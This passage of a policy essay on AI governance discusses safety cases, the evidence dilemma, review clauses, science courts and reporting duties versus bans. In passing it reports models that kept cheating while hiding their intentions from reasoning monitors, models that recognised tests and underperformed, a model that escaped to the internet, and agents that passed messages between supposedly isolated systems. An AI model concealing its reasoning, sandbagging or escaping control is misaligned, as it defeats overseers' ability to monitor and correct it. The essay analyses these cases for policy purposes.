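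Before the penalty, the written reasoning was a useful indicator because a model that was about to cheat would often write that it was going to. The penalty gave the model a reason to stop writing about shortcuts, but not necessarily to stop taking them. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already penalised reasoning about cheating on purpose. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), reports that under too much pressure a model kept cheating but hid its intentions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that earlier research, including work at Anthropic, had shown that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI told the magazine that it had designed its training to reduce the risk that models learn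 to hide their intentions.

Institutions can go wrong in the same way. If Congress rewarded an AI safety board for the number of flaws it found, the board could spend its time on trivial ones. If Congress rewarded it for a fall in reported incidents, it could stop asking developers about them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. Google could tell that its penalty hadn't worked, despite the 61 per cent fall, because it also measured the shortcuts that the model didn't mention. A board could have outsiders search a sample of models it had already checked, and compare their findings with its own reports.

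### Safety cases

Someone still has to explain how detection times, repaired flaws and broken safeguards together show that risk is lower. They can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

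OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

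A simple safety case for a training run might make the three claims in the table. The evidence comes from OpenAI's accounts, though the company doesn't present it in this form.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out | A model got out on 20 September by a route that nobody had closed |
| Monitors will notice if it does | They noticed that escape within 15 minutes | Nobody can count the escapes that monitors miss |
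| Staff can stop it before it does serious harm | Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of a decision | In September more than two hours passed before the stop |

Suppose each of these three protections fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. An additional 1 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all of them at once raises the risk to about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high. Such flaws are a realistic worry. In the July break-in, OpenAI's models used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated and to reach the internet.

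A safety case gives the reasoning behind a risk estimate, so a critic can ask why the protections should fail independently and point to the events of July. Given only a claim that the risk is one in a thousand, the critic can do little but believe it or not. A safety case therefore lets people scrutinize an expected result before anyone can know the realized one, though it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

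The people who write a safety case usually want permission to go ahead, and that can make the case unreliable. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the company's decisions, but neither is independent of the company. A safety case would do more to justify a public decision if a body outside the company could read and reject it, and if critics could see at least a version without the dangerous details.

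### Support for expertise and support for expert power

Interim results mainly support the second premise of the results argument, that experts reduce the harm from AI better than ordinary politics would. For some harms, they support quite well the claim that experts reduce harm. For example, CAISI's researchers found a working attack on ChatGPT Agent that members of Congress probably would not have found themselves.

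But CAISI did this with OpenAI's voluntary cooperation, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in a day. AISI can't compel developers, and OpenAI's own staff stopped the September training run. The best interim results therefore support giving experts access to models and listening to what they find. These results are much weaker evidence that experts should decide when a company may release a model, because elected politicians could make that decision using the same test results.

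Interim results give less support to the other premises. Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in make grave harm from AI more believable, but they don't show how likely it is. Whether a policy does more good than harm depends on the policy, and a one-day repair is a poor guide to the value of a long delay. To help people judge the limit on GPT-5.6, the government could publish the number of serious flaws that the first customers found and fixed during the thirteen days. The delay would look like a sensible precaution if they fixed 300 that criminals could have found with the same model, but if they fixed none, its defenders would have to rely on what officials expected in June.

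## Acting before the evidence is in

Officials have to decide whether to delay a model before they know what flaws will be found during the delay, and they may have no results of any kind at that point. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

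AI makes the dilemma worse because the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so these rules may now miss some capable models. Waiting doesn't necessarily bring better evidence either, because developers keep much of what they know about training problems and internal tests to themselves.

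### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding. They said risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools. For example, restricting a chatbot will save few lives if a poisoner can get the same instructions from a search engine.

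Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting too high a standard of evidence can keep governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could learn little from it. A good record can also mislead people about dangers that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

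Casper and colleagues also suspect the motives of some people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco companies spent years emphasising scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The 2024 article had seventeen authors and didn't disclose that five of them had company ties. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

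Bommasani and a larger group restated their position in July 2025, this time disclosing company ties, and the two sides agreed on a good deal. The group itself cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies as examples of how people misuse calls for evidence. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Most of this resembles the fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also supports reporting systems that generate evidence, though it acknowledges that much of the world's population is left out of the discussion.

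Even on restrictions, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help reduce that ignorance.

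This is a good answer for labels and reports, but it doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is still poor and only a substantive restriction would be strong enough. Defenders of early action can point to several conditions that would make acting early easier to accept, each of which helps with a different part of the results argument.

### Cheap measures that officials can undo

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a permanent ban on it would cost $200 million. Releasing it at once has an expected loss of $50 million, so the ban is the worse choice. But suppose officials can also delay the model for two weeks at a cost of $5 million, and testers can find out in that time whether it is dangerous. Officials would then ban it only if it is, which adds 5 per cent of $200 million, or $10 million, on average. The delay has an expected cost of $15 million,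 far less than releasing or banning the model at once.

Low cost and easy reversal therefore support the premise that a policy's benefits outweigh its costs. But the advantage depends on officials learning something from the tests. If they learn nothing, they will face the same choice two weeks later, and the delay will have raised the expected loss from $50 million to $55 million.

Casper and colleagues found that China, the EU and South Korea require companies to register advanced models with the government. If a legislature sets the threshold for registration badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork until it corrects the mistake. Orders to delay are harder to judge because officials may be able to lift them without undoing their effects. A small company could run out of money during a delay that a large one would hardly notice, and lifting the order would not bring the small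 company back.

### Measures that help whatever the risk

Better network security for hospitals might cost $30 million and prevent $40 million of damage by ordinary criminals. It would pay for itself even if AI added no danger, and be worth more if AI did. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind, as does Bommasani's group. An official can support such policies without proving the first premise of the results argument, that AI could cause grave harm.

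Among AI provisions, whistleblower protection comes close to meeting this condition. According to Casper and colleagues, China and the EU had such protections by early 2025. California has since added its own in SB 53. An employee who reports a falsified safety test does some good whether the model's risks are catastrophic or minor.

A government that adopts only measures that are worthwhile at every estimate of the danger is in effect acting on the lowest one. If the highest estimate is right, most of the danger may remain. Securing hospital networks, for example, does not stop an engineered virus. Somebody also has to choose the range of estimates, and the choice matters because a measure that is worthwhile at every risk between 1 and 10 per cent may be a waste of money at one in a million.

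### Triggers named in advance

A government can decide now to restrict models later if certain evidence appears. It could announce, for instance, that if a model completes an attack on a hospital network in a test, its developer may not release it until its safeguards reliably block such attacks. People who disagree about the danger can often agree on a rule like this. If the restriction would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer sees a 1 per cent chance of triggering it this year, the developer's expected cost is $1 million. An official who puts the chance at 20 per cent will think the rule much more useful, but both can accept it.

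Companies make similar promises, known as if-then commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. SB 53 makes some of these promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow their published plans. OpenAI's response to Astra's possible critical cyber capability shows how a trigger can work in practice.

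Triggers make the premise of grave harm easier to defend, because the restriction takes effect only when there is some sign of the harm. But a dangerous model may show no sign. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can recognise tests and have performed worse in them than they could elsewhere. The companies' documents also differ in the risks they cover and the action they require, and there is little evidence of how well they work. A company that writes its own trigger can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Writing the trigger into law would prevent this, but a badly chosen trigger would then take longer to correct.

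### Expiry dates and compulsory review

An expiry date shifts the burden of finding a majority from people who want to repeal a law to people who want to renew it. This helps with the premise missing from the results argument, about who may impose a policy, because elected politicians give their permission for a limited time and have to decide again after seeing how the experts used it.

The clearest recent AI example restricts states rather than developers. A bipartisan House proposal, which Lori Trahan drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have to act again to keep those laws suspended.

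Legislatures often renew measures because nobody wants to take the blame for ending them. Congress gave 16 of the surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A review may also have very little evidence to examine. With the figures from the earlier example of ten quiet years, three years without a catastrophe would multiply the odds that a policy works by only about 1.03. A review clause is therefore much more useful if the law also specifies what evidence the experts must collect beforehand. Conversely, a deadlocked legislature could let a useful restriction expire.

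### Predictions that can fail

Experts who want power before they have results could publish what they expect to happen. Suppose an AI board lists 20 events for the coming year, such as a model passing a particular hacking test, and gives each a 20 per cent chance. If the forecasts are right, about four of the events should happen. If the events are also independent, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that none will, so the board would need to explain its forecasts if the year ended without any.

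The *International AI Safety Report* applies part of this idea. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used new scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and no official loses any power if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. A legislature could go further and renew a board's powers only if the board's forecasts had been more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that last year's trend would continue.

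Published predictions would let people check the premise that experts do better than ordinary politics, at least as far as it depends on better foresight. But the board might pick easy questions, or predict events that its own policy then prevents. If it forecast 50 hospital break-ins, restricted a model and then saw only 20, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the restriction had worked. The board could avoid this second problem by predicting how models will do in tests run before anyone restricts them. A board that is good at predicting the results of hacking tests might still know little about the risk of human extinction.

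### Experts before a citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants experts to argue with one another in public. She adapts the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a "science court", in which scientists would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges. President Ford and 28 scientific organisations supported the proposal in the 1970s. Pamuk (2022) explains in *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* that Kantrowitz wanted the court to settle facts separately from values. She thinks this separation is a mistake and would replace the scientist judges with a jury of citizens.

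In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk describes a court in which scientists would defend two rival policies and question each other about their evidence. Randomly selected jurors would then recommend one of the policies. For GPT-5.6, one side could defend the thirteen-day limit and the other an immediate release. The side defending the limit would have to explain why parts of an attack were alarming when OpenAI had found no complete attack, while its opponents would have to explain why criminals wouldn't be able to assemble the parts. The jurors could also consider how long a hospital should wait for a useful tool, which isn't a scientific question.

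Pamuk thinks that hiding disagreement can damage trust more than showing it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, leading American health officials all told the public that masks didn't help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their advice in April 2020, many people didn't trust the new recommendation. She also cites the Obama administration's moratorium on research with lethal pathogens, which the government ended three years later with hardly any public record of its reasons. In Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), she proposes that scientific advisory committees should publish minority opinions.

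A science court would help show whether a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because jurors as well as scientists would weigh them. It would also help a little with the missing premise, since people other than the experts would choose between the policies. But nobody elected the jurors, so an elected body would still have to adopt their recommendation. The closest equivalent in AI policy is an outside audit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of advanced AI until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can contradict a company's own specialists, but has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the company that hired it.

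Pamuk accepts that jurors would need some scientific literacy, and that open disagreement might lead people to dismiss scientists altogether. A jury could hardly meet, hear the evidence and decide within thirteen days, so it would be better suited to setting a general threshold than to judging each new model. It would also be limited to choosing between two policies, so it couldn't recommend giving hospitals the model first unless one of the sides had proposed it.

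### What good procedure cannot repair

Several of these conditions, especially compulsory review and public hearings, improve the way experts make decisions and so contribute to throughput legitimacy. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Vivien Schmidt (2019) argues that people may accept less participation in return for better results, or the reverse, but that even an excellent process can't make up for bad results or too little participation.

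A bad process damages both input and output legitimacy. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, including its work on admitting new members to the EU, and gave opponents a new argument that the EU was undemocratic. An AI board that gave its friends early access to new models could likewise lose credit for attacks it had prevented. But following every rule wouldn't by itself give a board the right to rule.

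Schmidt considers good process indispensable for bodies that are far removed from voters and whose results remain uncertain for some time. An AI safety agency fits that description fairly well. This puts the agency in an awkward position, because good process is the most visible part of its legitimacy but can't replace input or output legitimacy.

Steffek (2019), who regards good results as a democratic value, is more critical. *The limits of proceduralism* argues that the boundaries of throughput legitimacy are unclear and that the idea "lends itself to apologetic uses" when people apply it to technocratic institutions. An agency could point to its published minutes and consultations whenever someone asked why it had so much power. Steffek also doubts that better procedures would do much for Europeans who are angry about migration or economic stagnation.

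Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, answer that nobody should expect good process alone to justify a government, but it can help people find particular faults. They cite research by Sandra Kröger, who found that some environmental and anti-poverty groups consulted by the EU were rather remote from their members. The EU could improve its consultations by fixing that, even if larger complaints remained unanswered.

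Some evidence supports Steffek's suspicion. *The Dilemmas of Pursuing ‘Throughput Legitimacy’ through Participatory Mechanisms* compares two ways technocratic bodies involved civil society. One was mostly for show and the other came close to best practice, but both relied on private negotiation to keep participants' support. So an AI board that held hearings might still make its real bargains outside them. That is a reason to publish the board's contacts with companies and not to treat the hearings as proof that the public had agreed.

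### A reporting duty and a ten-year ban

How far these conditions can justify a policy depends on what the policy demands. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a modest example, a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Another House measure would add outside audits. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

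Suppose-style figures can show how much a reporting duty and a hypothetical ten-year ban on training any model above a certain size would each have to achieve. If the duty costs $20 million a year, the ban costs $50 billion a year, and both aim to prevent a disaster that would cost $20 trillion, then without discounting the duty breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the disaster by one in a million. The ban breaks even if it lowers that probability by one in 400.

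| Chance of the disaster within ten years | Share of the danger the duty must remove | Share of the danger the ban must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | Impossible, since the ban costs more than the expected damage |
| 5% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 25% |

People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent could both support the duty if they thought it would do even a little good. The ban makes sense only to people who think the risk is fairly high and expect the ban to remove much of it.

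The duty is also much easier to undo than the ban. If Congress repealed the duty, companies would stop filing reports the next day. Ending the ban after ten years wouldn't give patients the medicines that researchers might have found in that time, and many of the scientists would have moved to other countries or other work. The duty also produces evidence about large models, while the ban stops people from producing some of it. Researchers could still study smaller models, but officials reviewing the ban might know less about the danger of large ones than they would after ten years of reports.

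These differences affect how much authorisation each policy needs. For the duty, Congress could pass a short law that states its purpose and lets an agency write the forms. If the need for justification grows with the sacrifice, as Scharpf argues, the ban needs much more authorisation. It would redistribute wealth and opportunities on a large scale, which Tucker's tests reserve for elected politicians. After hearing from the people who would lose most, Congress should therefore decide for itself how large a model must be to fall under the ban, how long the ban lasts and whether anyone receives compensation. It should also have to renew the ban well before ten years have passed. Specialists could advise on all of this, but a general instruction to keep AI safe would be too vague to authorise them to impose the ban.

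The strongest American proposals are milder than the ban. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe three further proposals that would create a regulator with a similar power. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Officials would use these considerable powers against particular models after evaluating them, whereas the ban would cover every large model before it existed.

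Even the duty to report has opponents, who say that it would burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the reports persuaded politicians to adopt them, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. Their reply is convincing, but companies also have a legal reason to worry. Lawyers warn them against putting dangers in writing because opponents can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues welcome this pressure because it should encourage companies to take more care. It could also encourage companies to look less hard for dangers if the law requires them to report only what they happen to find. The duty would work better if it also required them to run certain tests.

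### When review comes too late

Reviewing a policy later doesn't help if the disaster is the first clear evidence that the policy was too weak. Suppose a developer wants to publish a powerful model so that anyone can download it. Officials see a 4 per cent chance that the model would help somebody start an epidemic that does $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $4 billion. Waiting six months would cost $1 billion, and by then testers would recognise three quarters of dangerous models. That would reduce the risk to 1 per cent and the expected damage to $1 billion, for a total of $2 billion including the cost of waiting. If officials instead allowed the release and reviewed it six months later, the testers would learn just as much, but the expected loss would still be $4 billion because nobody could recall the copies.

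When a release can't be undone, experts need the authority to act before the results are known. Congress could pass a law in advance that let a board postpone such a release. The board would have to hear the developer, publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could, and end the delay after six months unless Congress voted to extend it. The board would justify its decision by the results it expected and the terms of its delegation, and it wouldn't have to claim afterwards that it had prevented an epidemic.

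Officials can call almost any harm irreversible, so the law could require them to explain how the harm would come about and why nobody could reverse it. The second point is easy to show for a model that people can copy freely, but much harder for one that runs only on the developer's own computers. Officials would also have to count irreversible harm caused by delay. The death of a patient during the six months because a medicine came too late would count as much as a death from the epidemic.

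Loss of control over AI is the hardest case. There is no agreed theory of how it would happen, so six months of testing might teach officials very little, and a delay that teaches nothing only adds to the ban's drawbacks. Defenders of a longer ban therefore have to explain what else the time would achieve. They might say that researchers would use it to build safeguards that work on more capable models. Congress could set milestones for that research and check them every two years. But if the researchers missed every milestone, opponents would call the ban a failure, and defenders would say that the world was still not ready for larger models. Congress would have to decide between them without knowing whether a loss of control would ever have happened.
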